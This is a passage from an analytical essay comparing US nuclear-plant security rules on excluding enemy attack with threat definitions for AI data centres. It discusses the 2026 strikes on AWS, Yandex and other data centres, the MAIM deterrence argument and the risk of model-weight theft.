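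The attacks of September 2001 reopened the argument over the exclusion. Some commenters on the revised DBT said that "enemy of the state", the usual short name for the exclusion, was too ambiguous to excuse anyone from building defences. Others noted that the NRC's 1994 description of an enemy seemed to fit an organisation like al-Qaeda, and asked how the DBT related to such a group. Industry commenters argued that the DBT already described the largest threat a private force could face, so any increase would conflict with 10 CFR 50.13.

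The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied in 2007 that the exclusion in 10 CFR 50.13 was mainly meant for attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The design basis threat (DBT) applies regardless of who sent the attackers, and an attack can exceed it without coming from an enemy of the state. The NRC can also strengthen the DBT without necessarily affecting the exclusion, for instance if private guards acquire better means of responding.

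The difference between the literal wording and the NRC's approach is easiest to see in examples.

| Attack | 10 CFR 50.13, read literally | The NRC's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Armed team with a truck bomb, sent secretly by a foreign government | No duty to prepare, because sabotage by an enemy government is included | Operator must defend if the team is within the DBT |
| Same team, sent by a domestic extremist group | Depends on whether the group is an "enemy" | Operator must defend if the team is within the DBT |
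| Airliner hijacked by foreign terrorists | Probably no duty, if the hijackers count as an enemy "other person" | Beyond the DBT, but operator must be able to limit the damage |
| Missile fired by a foreign army | No duty | No duty to stop it, though general plans for fires and explosions would help |

The NRC's approach fits poorly with the regulation's text, which explicitly mentions sabotage and "other person". It is still the better rule, because guards can't find out who sent an armed team before deciding whether to resist it, and a fence that stops extremists will also stop equally well-armed commandos. In practice, the NRC has narrowed the exclusion to something close to military attack without changing the regulation's wider wording.

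### What a private guard force can reasonably do

Setting aside who the attacker is, the only limit on the DBT is what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The NRC declined to define "reasonably" in detail because it thought prescriptive criteria would unduly restrict its judgement.

Air attack failed this test partly because guards lack the weapons to stop it. The NRC added that air-defence missiles could hurt people living nearby, and that the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Transportation and Justice would decide whether to station them at a plant. Although the NRC can excuse operators from defending against a threat, it has no power to require the armed forces to do so instead.

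In 2005, Congress gave the NRC authority to let guards use more sophisticated weapons, though still not the most powerful ones. A test that depends on what guards may carry can therefore give different results for the same attacker in different years or countries.

The test also covers only what guards can fight, so it leaves out defences such as a steel barrier around a reactor, which don't depend on anyone having permission to fire. A dispute over such barriers went to court.

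### The Ninth Circuit case

The campaigning organisation Public Citizen and a Californian group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, had already sued the NRC once over the DBT. According to Public Citizen, the NRC had unlawfully changed the DBT without the proper procedure, and the lawsuit became moot when the agency agreed to make a formal rule. The two groups then challenged that rule because it left out air attack. New York State brought its own challenge, and California supported the challengers. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected their case on 24 July 2009.

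The challengers argued that the private-guard-force test was new and contradicted the NRC's earlier practice. Hall, who wrote the court's opinion, disagreed because she found the same idea in the NRC's decisions since 1977, although the agency had never set it out in one place. Guards could actively engage every adversary in the DBT, but not an airliner. Attackers use a truck or a boat to get into a site, and guards can fight them when they climb out. An airliner works more like a missile, so guards have no attackers to fight after the impact.

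The NRC considers passive measures such as walls only against threats already in the DBT, and the court accepted this approach. Attack by an airliner stays out of the DBT because guards can't fight it, so the NRC had no obligation to consider steel barriers against it as part of this rule. This reasoning is coherent as administrative law but unconvincing as engineering, since a barrier is most valuable against the attacks that guards can't fight.

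The challengers also argued that a rule leaving out air attack did not give the public the adequate protection that the law requires. Hall answered that adequate protection allows some risk. The NRC thought the remaining risk acceptable because other federal agencies were working to prevent hijackings and measures at the plants would limit the damage from a crash. She thought it reasonable to treat aircraft differently from trucks and boats, because there are far fewer aircraft and federal agencies watch the airspace more closely than anyone can watch every road and waterway. She found no evidence that the NRC had left out air attack because of cost.

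Courts review decisions like this one only for serious defects, such as ignoring an important part of the problem. The ruling therefore establishes that the NRC could lawfully leave the danger to other agencies, provided it had a rational explanation, but not that the NRC was correct about the danger.

Thomas accepted the private-guard-force test as a way of dividing work between companies and the state, but he would have sent the exclusion of air attack back to the NRC. Several studies in the public record, some commissioned by the NRC, had found that some nuclear facilities might not withstand an airliner crash. The NRC relied on its own unpublished studies, which found a serious release of radioactivity unlikely, and didn't mention the studies with contrary findings. Thomas also couldn't see why the NRC considered barriers so important against truck bombs but wouldn't consider them against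 aircraft.

His point about the studies is hard to answer. The NRC may have had good reasons to prefer its newer research, but it didn't give them, and even the judges hadn't seen the research. The government's share of the defence needs evidence just as the operator's does. A regulator that leaves out a threat because its consequences would be limited has to show that they would be limited.

Hall wrote in a footnote to her opinion that the very broad discretion the AEC had in Siegel's case to ignore enemy attack and sabotage "would not apply today". The NRC has since set its own DBTs as part of adequate protection, and Congress has told it to consider a list of terrorist threats. 10 CFR 50.13 remains in force, but the NRC could no longer defend an exclusion simply by saying, as the AEC did in 1967, that hostile attack is irrelevant to a licence.

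### The aircraft-impact rule

While that case was before the court, the NRC was finishing 10 CFR 50.150, which requires a new reactor's design to keep the fuel safe if a large airliner hits the reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service, the applicant's analysis must be realistic and the design must rely less on action by operators.

The first proposal, in October 2007, was milder than the final rule. It would have required applicants to assess an aircraft crash and describe how their designs would avoid or limit its effects, but it exempted designs that the NRC had already certified. One of these was Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, though Westinghouse had already asked to strengthen it with steel plates. In February 2009 the commissioners voted 3–1 to cover all new reactors, and the final rule added specific results that each design must achieve.

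This approach falls between ignoring an attack and requiring the operator to defeat it. Guards still don't have to stop an airliner, and mock attackers don't simulate one. Hall and Thomas cite the NRC's statement that the new features give a margin of safety far beyond what the law requires. That classification matters in practice because the NRC may consider costs when it asks for more than adequate protection.

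The rule also avoids the AEC's objection that nobody can predict an enemy's choice of weapon, because the NRC picked one object, a large commercial aircraft, and asked what it would do to the building. Engineers can calculate the damage without knowing whether the pilot is a hijacker or a foreign officer.

Existing reactors don't have to meet the new design standard. Most of their designers had never analysed a deliberate crash by a large airliner, so these are the plants where it is least certain that the building would survive one. The NRC decided that the plans it had already ordered for large fires and explosions were enough. The difficulty of strengthening a wall around a working reactor raises the cost of protection without reducing the danger. The rule also doesn't cover missiles. A building that can survive an airliner crash may survive some missiles too, but nobody has to show that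 it would.

### What the state takes on

The IAEA's guidance, like the American rules, lets a government excuse operators from defending against the strongest attackers. But the guidance also makes the state mainly responsible for that defence and tells it to plan for such attackers, whereas 10 CFR 50.13 excuses operators without specifying who must defend against those attackers instead.

American agencies have filled part of this gap by other means. In March 2006 the NRC held an exercise with the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the military command that defends North America, to confirm who would do what if someone attacked a plant with an aircraft. Hall and Thomas also note that the aviation authority and the Department of Defense have acted more than once to protect the airspace above particular plants when a threat seemed credible. These arrangements are for terrorists in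 aircraft and give little indication of what would happen to a plant in a war.

On 4 March 2022, Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, after fighting that set fire to a training building on the site. Ukrainian staff kept running the plant under occupation. By that September, all six reactors had stopped generating electricity. The plant also repeatedly lost its outside power supply, which it needs for cooling even when the reactors are off. US rules don't apply in Ukraine, but the case can be used to test the reasons behind them.

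Russia's capture of the Ukrainian plant supports the argument from practicability. No private guard force could have held the site against an invading army, and a licence condition requiring it to would have been pointless. The argument that defence is the state's task also holds as to who was responsible, since nobody would blame the plant's operator for losing to Russia. But Ukraine's armed forces had that task and couldn't keep the plant, so a regulator who leaves out military attack still has to ask what happens if the army loses.

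Events since 1968 have also strengthened Siegel's argument about time. Nuclear plants run for decades, and a judgement about which governments are hostile may not last nearly as long. When Zaporizhzhia's first reactor began supplying power in the mid-1980s, Russia and Ukraine belonged to the same country, and a Soviet engineer would have been very unlikely to consider Moscow a threat to the plant.

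Ordinary safety equipment provided most of the help after the troops arrived. Diesel generators kept the cooling systems running when the outside power failed, and strong containment buildings gave some protection against stray fire. The AEC had observed in 1967 that containment and rapid shutdown, though meant for another purpose, could be useful in an enemy attack. American operators must still provide such equipment, because 10 CFR 50.13 exempts them only from measures meant specifically to protect against enemy attack.

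But generators need fuel, and reactors need rested staff who can speak freely to their managers and their regulator. An occupying army can interfere with all of this for years. An operator could prepare for some of it without weapons, for example by agreeing in advance when to shut the reactors down as a front line approaches, or by storing more fuel than an ordinary power cut would require. The AEC based its case for the exemption on defences that no company could build. But the exemption covers "other measures" as well as design features, so an American operator need not take even these precautions, which it could easily afford, if their only purpose is to prepare for an enemy.

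## State attacks on data centres, from covert sabotage to open strikes

A standard for AI data centres could follow the NRC and leave military attack to the government. Operators would then need to know where a covert state operation ends and a military attack begins. The usual test is whether the state acts openly. This works for a spy or a missile, but it is harder to apply when a state sends drones that nobody claims or cuts a site's power with malware. Other tests put the boundary in different places.

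### Where covert ends and military begins

Five features of an attack could decide the matter:

- Means: the attack is military if typically only armed forces could carry it out, which is close to how the NRC reads 10 CFR 50.13.
- Openness: it is military if the state behind it admits it or makes no effort to hide it.
- Attribution: it is military if the victim can show which state was responsible, even if that state denies it.
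- Aim: it is military if the attacker wants to destroy, disable or occupy the site, not copy something from it.
- State of war: it is military if the attacker's state is already fighting the country where the site stands.

Suppose five attacks happen in peacetime. Malware shuts down a data centre's power supply, and investigators trace it to a foreign government that denies it. A dozen people with rifles break in and copy the weights for a foreign government, which investigators identify despite its denial. Small drones carrying explosives take off from a lorry inside the country and wreck the cooling equipment, and nobody finds out who sent them. The country's own government announces that it is taking over the site and sends in soldiers. A foreign state fires a missile at the building and says so.

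The table shows whether each of these counts as a military attack.

| Attack | Means | Openness | Attribution | Aim | State of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of the power supply | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable armed team | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Drones launched from inside the country | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Seizure by the host government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it only wants a copy of the weights | No |
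| Missile strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only once it has happened |

The last test is hard to apply even to a missile strike, because a first strike can start the war that makes the strike count as military. Legal scholars writing for Just Security conclude that this happened in the Gulf in March 2026, when Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain itself began an international armed conflict with those two states. An operator planning in peacetime can't use this test, because it can classify a first strike only after it has happened.

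Sabotage shows why it is dangerous for a standard to exempt attacks based on the attacker's aim. If operators did not have to defend against any foreign state that wanted to disable the site, they could leave their power controls open to malware, even though they are able to protect those controls. Read literally, 10 CFR 50.13 has the same fault, since it excuses reactor operators from preparing for sabotage by an enemy.

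Knowing who was behind an attack helps a government decide whether to retaliate, but investigators may need months to find out, which is too late to help guards facing an armed team.

Means is the best of the five for an operator, though cheap drones have made it less clear-cut. A criminal gang could probably carry out the drone attack, so it isn't limited to armies, yet a private guard force may be unable to stop it. Stokel-Walker notes in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of an article from Scientific American, that aviation law usually forbids jamming drones or shooting them down without official permission. The NRC's two standards, what only a foreign military could do and what private guards can reasonably resist, lead to the same result for a missile but different results for a drone, as they did for a hijacked airliner.

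A standard that excludes military attack because defence is the state's job needs to treat seizure by the host government separately. Such a seizure is military by nearly every test, but a data centre cannot rely on the government to defend against it, because the government is the attacker. RAND's example of a military takeover, in Myanmar, was of this kind.

Openness still matters to a planner because a state that doesn't mind being identified can fire large numbers of missiles and repeat the attack soon after. A state that wants to deny its part has to keep the operation small and avoid weapons that can easily be traced to it.

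### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, began to lose service in the UAE. AWS said only that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire, 404 Media reported, and did not confirm that Iran was responsible. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported AWS's first statement that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Tech Policy Press called this the first publicly confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run computing on the largest scale.

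The drone impacts caused only part of the damage. At the first site, the fire department shut off both the mains power and the generators while it fought the fire. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes AWS's summary, which lists structural damage, disrupted power and further damage from the water used to put out fires. Servers that no drone hit could therefore still lose power or suffer water damage. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the ride-hailing company Careem all reported outages, according to Tech Policy Press.

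AWS divides each region into "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres, so that a failure in one zone doesn't stop the others. This protects well against accidents, which rarely happen in two buildings at once, but an attacker can choose to hit both. In Bahrain the company lost one zone in March and another in April, which took the whole region offline, and in the UAE all three zones were affected.

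AWS spent six months trying to recover customer data stored there. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, so that data was permanently lost. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS's update as saying that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers had already moved to other regions, partly because AWS had urged them to after the first strike.

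AWS's statement is unusually useful because it shows that the company had designed its service to withstand some losses and knew afterwards that this one was larger. The statement describes something like a design basis, defined by how many buildings could fail rather than by who might attack them.

The Bahrain damage is harder to classify than the damage in the UAE. AWS described a drone strike close to its building. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down, and Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, a Slovenian overview, says it is unclear whether Iran aimed at the site. The first Bahrain strike may therefore not have been an attack on a data centre. It still took customers offline, so a standard that covers only attacks aimed at the facility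 would leave out a danger to sites near military targets.

Iran openly acknowledged its part. Its state media called the AWS sites legitimate targets, saying the US military was using AI systems hosted on AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude, to analyse intelligence and simulate war. The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether the damaged buildings had military uses, and an article in The Laconia Daily Sun cites an American rule that cloud providers must keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases unless they have special permission. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers a simpler explanation, that Iran wanted to restore deterrence by harming America's allies in the Gulf.

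*Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a data centre serving both soldiers and civilians may be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes. But the law protects a data centre only from states that obey it, and an operator that takes on military customers may give an enemy a better argument for attacking.

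American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March, according to Lawfare. The digital-rights organisation SMEX places them in Tehran and says one was reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Far less is known about these strikes than about Iran's strikes on AWS.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

On 6 April 2026, The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* reported a threat against a new kind of target. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a huge AI campus that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other American firms. A video from Iran's Revolutionary Guard showed the construction site from above. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE*, a military spokesman said that if the United States attacked Iranian power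 plants, Iran would destroy energy and technology infrastructure across the region in which Americans held shares. This is deterrence by threatening something valuable, and that value need not depend on what the AI can do.

Iran did not carry out the threat, but at about the same time it claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, a claim the city's media office initially called "fake news", according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

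The threat, and the strikes before it, seem to have changed the project anyway. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters report in the Straits Times, relies on six unnamed people. The planned single campus of ten square miles and five gigawatts will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling, and may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead with some changes to protect it from air attack.

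G42 said work was progressing as planned and it was continuously reviewing the details. Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final plan, so the dispersal is likely but not certain. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* presents the dispersal as settled and as a victory for Iran, which goes well beyond the Reuters report it draws on.

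If the report is right, the UAE's government supplies interceptors and the builder supplies concrete, distance and spare cooling. This is close to the division of work that the IAEA's guidance suggests for threats an operator can't defeat. But the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so the government and the company are closely tied. An American operator would have to ask the armed forces for help and might not get it.

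In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

### Strikes in Russia and Ukraine

By then data centres had also become targets in the war in Ukraine. Russia hit several in Kyiv during September, including sites of De Novo, New-Telco and United DC, and later ones belonging to Vodafone and Omega Telecom. It hit a bank's data centre in Kyiv in early October. The most recent strike listed in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a report by the Russian technology outlet CNews, was a drone attack on a data centre in Dnipro on the night before 2 December. Russia's Defence Ministry announced these attacks itself and said that the sites handled intelligence or communications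 for Ukraine's armed forces, which nobody outside the ministry appears to have confirmed.

MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting firm, lost its Kyiv data centre in a strike on 23 September. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, Stokel-Walker reports, because the firm had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere at the time.

Ukraine struck back in October, attacking three data centres of Yandex, Russia's main search and internet company. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* dates the attacks to 8, 9 and 11 October. Yandex had five data centres in all, and rebuilding these three could take up to six months, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026). Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating.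 In November, Yandex's cloud business said it could not restore 2.84 per cent of its customers' data, though customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The cloud business has since opened another zone at an undisclosed location.

MiroHost's method would be harder for a Russian company to copy because, as the Indian newspaper Mint points out, Russia's rules on keeping data inside the country limit the use of foreign backups. The rules are meant to give the state control over data, but they also leave more of it within range of drones.

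On 14 October, drones hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is building in Balakovo, a city south-east of Moscow. The wider attack on the city killed one person and damaged homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The bank said its services were running normally, although some users reported problems, including with its AI assistant GigaChat.

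These attacks are clearly military, but they are less open than Russia's. Ukrainian authorities did not comment on the Balakovo strike, though Fire Point, a private Ukrainian arms company, confirmed it with a taunt on social media. UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank"* reports that President Zelenskyy had described the strikes on Russian data centres as a response in kind to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. If an attack counted as open only when officials made a statement about it, one strike in the same series might be classed as military and the next as covert.

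Ukraine's intended target is also unclear at Sasovo, where it hit the first of the Yandex sites. The data centre stands in the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's arms industry and is under British sanctions. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, written just after the strike, does not establish whether the drones were meant for the data centre or the factory. Strikes on two more Yandex sites in the next three days make it hard to believe that the data centre was hit by accident.

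Russia's government responded much as the UAE's did. On 21 October, its digital ministry circulated recommendations that include anti-drone nets, jamming, camouflage, blast protection and building underground, according to TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar*. The ministry sorts data centres into strategic, economic and corporate sites. These categories grade the sites by importance rather than the attackers by strength, so they aren't a threat definition, but a government could use them to require some sites to withstand stronger attackers than others.

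### Cloud sites, AI sites and the edge of the war

Most of these buildings were not AI data centres in the sense of sites built to train and run large models.

| Site | Attacker, 2026 | What the site was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE and Bahrain | Iran, March and April | Cloud services | Long outages; some data permanently lost |
| At least two in Tehran | United States and Israel, reported, March | Unclear; one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard | Extent of damage unclear |
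| Stargate UAE | Iran, threat in April | AI, under construction | No strike |
| Kyiv and Dnipro | Russia, September to December | Cloud, hosting, banking and telecoms | One hosting site destroyed; other damage varied or unknown |
| Three Yandex sites | Ukraine, October | Cloud services; two also served AI | Widespread outages; some data permanently lost |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | Ukraine, October | Banking and state services, with a supercomputer planned | Damage to a building under construction |

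The strikes on Yandex are the clearest case of an attack that reached AI hardware. The company's three supercomputers were in the data centres that Ukraine hit, and they ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. Fire Point claimed that all three machines had gone offline, which could mean only that they had lost power. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the strikes damaged equipment for training AI, according to Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικά drones χτύπησαν το μεγαλύτερο data center της Ρωσίας*, which relays a Reuters report.

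All the attacks took place in countries that were at war or within range of one, and every attacker already had a reason to hit its enemy's economy. The attacks show that states will bomb data centres during a war and that drones are enough to do it, but they don't show whether a state at peace would bomb one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), a security consultant says that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority", although operators had long worried about car bombs.

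### Would a rival attack a project that was winning?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, gives a reason why a state at peace might attack another country's data centres. Suppose one country comes close to building an AI that would let it dominate all the others. If the project succeeds, its rivals are at that country's mercy. If the country loses control of the AI, they may suffer along with everyone else. The paper argues that either prospect gives them a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.

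Great powers could attack each other's AI projects, starting with covert cyberattacks and moving to missile strikes on data centres if those failed. Because each can do this to the others, none can expect to race to dominance undisturbed. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position, and that governments should make it safer by agreeing on which steps lead to which responses, letting each other check what large projects are doing, and putting big data centres away from cities.

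Keeping data centres vulnerable helps stability, a conclusion that matters for defining the threat. If a country could bury its data centres too deep for anyone to reach, its rivals would lose their means of stopping it and might attack before construction was finished. In 1972, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would remain exposed to the other's retaliation.

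The weights would still need protection, because the same paper calls for governments to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A site could have excellent defences against theft and none against a missile, which is roughly what RAND's 2024 measures would produce.

A state that is prepared to attack a rival's AI project may not know when to act. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and the site's electricity use is hard to disguise. A model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, described by Help Net Security, includes an estimate that one site in Indiana draws 751 megawatts. But the same chips can serve customers or automate AI research, and the important advance might be a better algorithm, which no satellite can see. A rival could therefore strike too late, or strike a project that was never a threat. Defenders of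 MAIM can answer that spies and inspectors would see more than satellites do, and that a government unsure where its rival's limit lies may stop well short of it. The second argument applies only to cautious governments, because a government that expects to be bombed whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

The 2026 strikes are more direct evidence on whether destroying buildings would work. Most AWS customers carried on elsewhere. A lab with copies of its weights and code in a second city would also keep them, and its researchers would keep their knowledge. It would lose computing power, which it could buy again. The counterargument is that a large training run is much harder to move than a bank's website, because it needs many thousands of advanced chips working together, and that the attacker can strike again. Months of delay might also be enough if they gave the two sides time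 to negotiate. This argument seems fairly strong when the target is a country under sanctions, like Russia, and weaker when it is the United States, whose companies get priority access to the best chips.

Escalation is a more serious objection. Mutual assured destruction deters both sides because whoever launched a nuclear attack would also be destroyed. Under MAIM, the threatened response is itself a first strike on the territory of a country that may have nuclear weapons. To be deterred, that country's government has to believe its rival would take that risk to stop a computing project. It might not believe this, and might build faster instead.

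The covert steps are meant to help here, because a state can use them before anyone fires a missile. The Maryland and Sandia researchers likewise note that cyberattacks and interference with cooling, power or supply chains leave less evidence of who acted. That makes them less risky to use but worse as deterrents, since a government that thinks its cooling failed by accident will repair it and continue. If it wrongly blames a third country, an unplanned war could follow. Operators also have good reason to block covert sabotage, because the same controls protect them against criminals and spies. The better those controls work, the sooner a determined rival runs out of options short of a strike.

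Vulnerability can also provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. A rival that can destroy a project now, but fears it won't be able to next year, has a reason to strike now. Supporters can fairly reply that the planned hardening causes this problem, and that both sides should agree not to harden. But such an agreement would need a way to distinguish a bunker meant to shelter an AI project from a rival superpower from one meant to keep out Iranian drones. The UAE is considering protection because of attacks that had nothing to do with anyone's bid for AI dominance. Russia is doing the same, and estimates of how far it is behind in AI range from nine months, which is Sberbank's own figure, to as much as five years.

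The attacks on Yandex and Sberbank come closest to MAIM of any in 2026, because they appeared to target Russia's effort to compete in AI, according to Reuters. But the resemblance is weak at best, since Zelenskyy described them as retaliation and Russia wasn't near dominance in AI. Neither the UAE nor Russia seems to have concluded, after its data centres were bombed, that leaving them exposed was safer.

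An operator can't easily make a site vulnerable to some attackers and not others, but it could roughly do so by defending against terrorists and small-scale strikes while leaving the site within reach of the few states whose threat is supposed to keep the peace. For example, nets and jammers that stop a few cheap drones would do little against a great power's missile force. The operator would be deliberately excluding military attack because the country might be safer if its enemies could destroy the site, a reason the AEC never gave in 1967.

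## How AI facilities differ from nuclear sites

When the AEC excused reactor owners from preparing for enemy attack, it argued that no company could build against every weapon and that defence was the government's job. The owner of a data centre could make the same argument. But data centres differ from nuclear sites in what an attack would do to people outside the site, whether anyone would notice a theft, and what the owner may legally do to stop one, and a threat definition also depends on these factors.

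### Harm outside the fence

Reactor fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, so a plant needs cooling even when it generates no electricity. If the cooling fails for several hours, or an explosion breaks the containment, radioactive material can escape. In *Dangerous forces*, an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Zeith and Giorgou (2022) describe particles drifting vast distances downwind, and leaks into soil and groundwater that could poison plants and animals hundreds of kilometres away. Some people would fall ill only years later.

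According to the Congressional Research Service, each operator of a US nuclear plant must maintain warning systems and evacuation plans for the area within about 10 miles. Plans to stop people consuming contaminated food and water must cover 50 miles. Many states also plan to give out iodine pills within the 10-mile zone.

A fire at a data centre could kill people who work there, but unlike a nuclear reactor, the building contains nothing that could contaminate a region. The direct loss is mainly service, hardware and time. Losing service can still hurt the public, as the bank outages after the Iranian strikes on AWS did, and patients might die if a hospital depended on a destroyed site. But the hospital could have arranged a backup with another provider, whereas a farmer downwind of a reactor has no similar way to prepare for the contamination of their land.

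If saboteurs cut all power to a data centre, it shuts down and loses the work its machines have done since the last checkpoint. A nuclear reactor would also shut down, but its fuel would go on producing heat. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026), by the legal researcher Janakan Muthukumar, describes the danger at the Ukrainian plant as cumulative for this reason. Shelling, power cuts, damaged radiation monitors and pressure on staff can all bring a plant closer to disaster even if nobody hits the reactor. Muthukumar adds that nuclear sites vary a good deal, and that many research reactors hold much less material than a power plant, so the damage would probably be more localised.

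The NRC's definition of sabotage excludes attacks that only stop a plant from producing electricity. A missile strike on a data centre would do roughly the same thing, stopping the service. An AI standard that likewise counted only sabotage that directly endangers people nearby would exclude almost every attack meant to destroy a data centre. To cover those attacks, the standard would have to treat the service itself as worth defending.

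### Theft with nothing missing

According to Lackner and Kara (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, access to nuclear material is generally the main obstacle for a terrorist group that wants a crude bomb. International rules sort this material by type and weight. The most sensitive category starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An operator can weigh what it holds and compare the result with its records. A large theft leaves a noticeable shortfall, but a gradual loss of tiny amounts may be hard to spot because measurements have some error.

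A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. The operator can learn of it only by detecting the copying, perhaps through an odd login or an unusual flow of data out of the building, or by hearing later that someone else is running its model. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in important American networks for months or even years. The closest equivalent to nuclear material accounting is measuring the data that leaves, which RAND thinks is easier because the files are so large.

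Police can end the danger from stolen plutonium by recovering all of it, but if they find a stolen copy of a model, they can't tell whether the thief made another. The Department of Energy can therefore plan to recover stolen material as a last resort, while an AI company has to stop the theft before a copy gets out. RAND knows of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

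A nuclear thief also has to be physically present. Hackers may help, for example by disabling an alarm, but Lackner and Kara think an attacker would probably still need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk sites. Guards therefore get a chance to stop nearly every such theft. Someone stealing model weights may never enter the country where the data centre is, and only seven of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve unauthorised physical access. A threat definition built around an armed team, with hacking as support, suits a plutonium store much better than a data centre.

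An operator can make securing an AI facility more like securing a nuclear site by keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection, as the SL5 draft proposes. A thief must then come in person, recruit an insider or tamper with equipment before delivery, so guards and locked doors matter more. This works best for models that a company uses only for its own research. RAND assumes that commercial models must be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them.

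### Old models and old plutonium

Half of any stock of plutonium-239, the kind used in weapons, will still exist in 24,000 years, but a stolen model starts losing value almost at once because better models appear and rivals find cheaper ways to match it. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, as it roughly did between 2012 and 2023, a rival could match a $200 million training run after two years with about $25 million of computing.

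Stealing a model's weights is most useful while the model is still ahead of its competitors. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, identifies countries that lag behind as the main beneficiaries, since stolen weights and training data can speed up their own work. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, asks why weight security still matters if China is catching up and may be releasing most of its models openly. Weight security matters much less when anyone can download an equally capable model. RAND likewise sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model after its owner has published it.

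This might suggest a weaker threat definition for AI than for plutonium, or one that relaxes as a model ages. Relaxing it with age is sensible for individual models but not for the building, because a company will probably keep training new models there that are worth stealing. Age also reduces a model's competitive value more reliably than its danger. A model that could help someone make a weapon this year could still do so in five years, unless defences against that weapon have improved.

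### Could a stolen model match a nuclear disaster?

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that some experts think advanced models could soon rival nuclear weapons in strategic importance and pose catastrophic risks if stolen. On that view, data centres are not the lesser danger that the comparison so far suggests. The article draws a historical comparison with Los Alamos, the closed town where American scientists built the atomic bomb under constant surveillance.

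Stolen model weights are dangerous because they can be misused. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a customer who keeps making them, but it can't do this to a thief running a private copy. Lackner and Kara point out that a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on a model whose weights are public, and a thief with stolen weights is in much the same position. Someone could then use the model to help design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The harm could exceed that from a wrecked reactor, and the thief could pass copies to any number of other groups.

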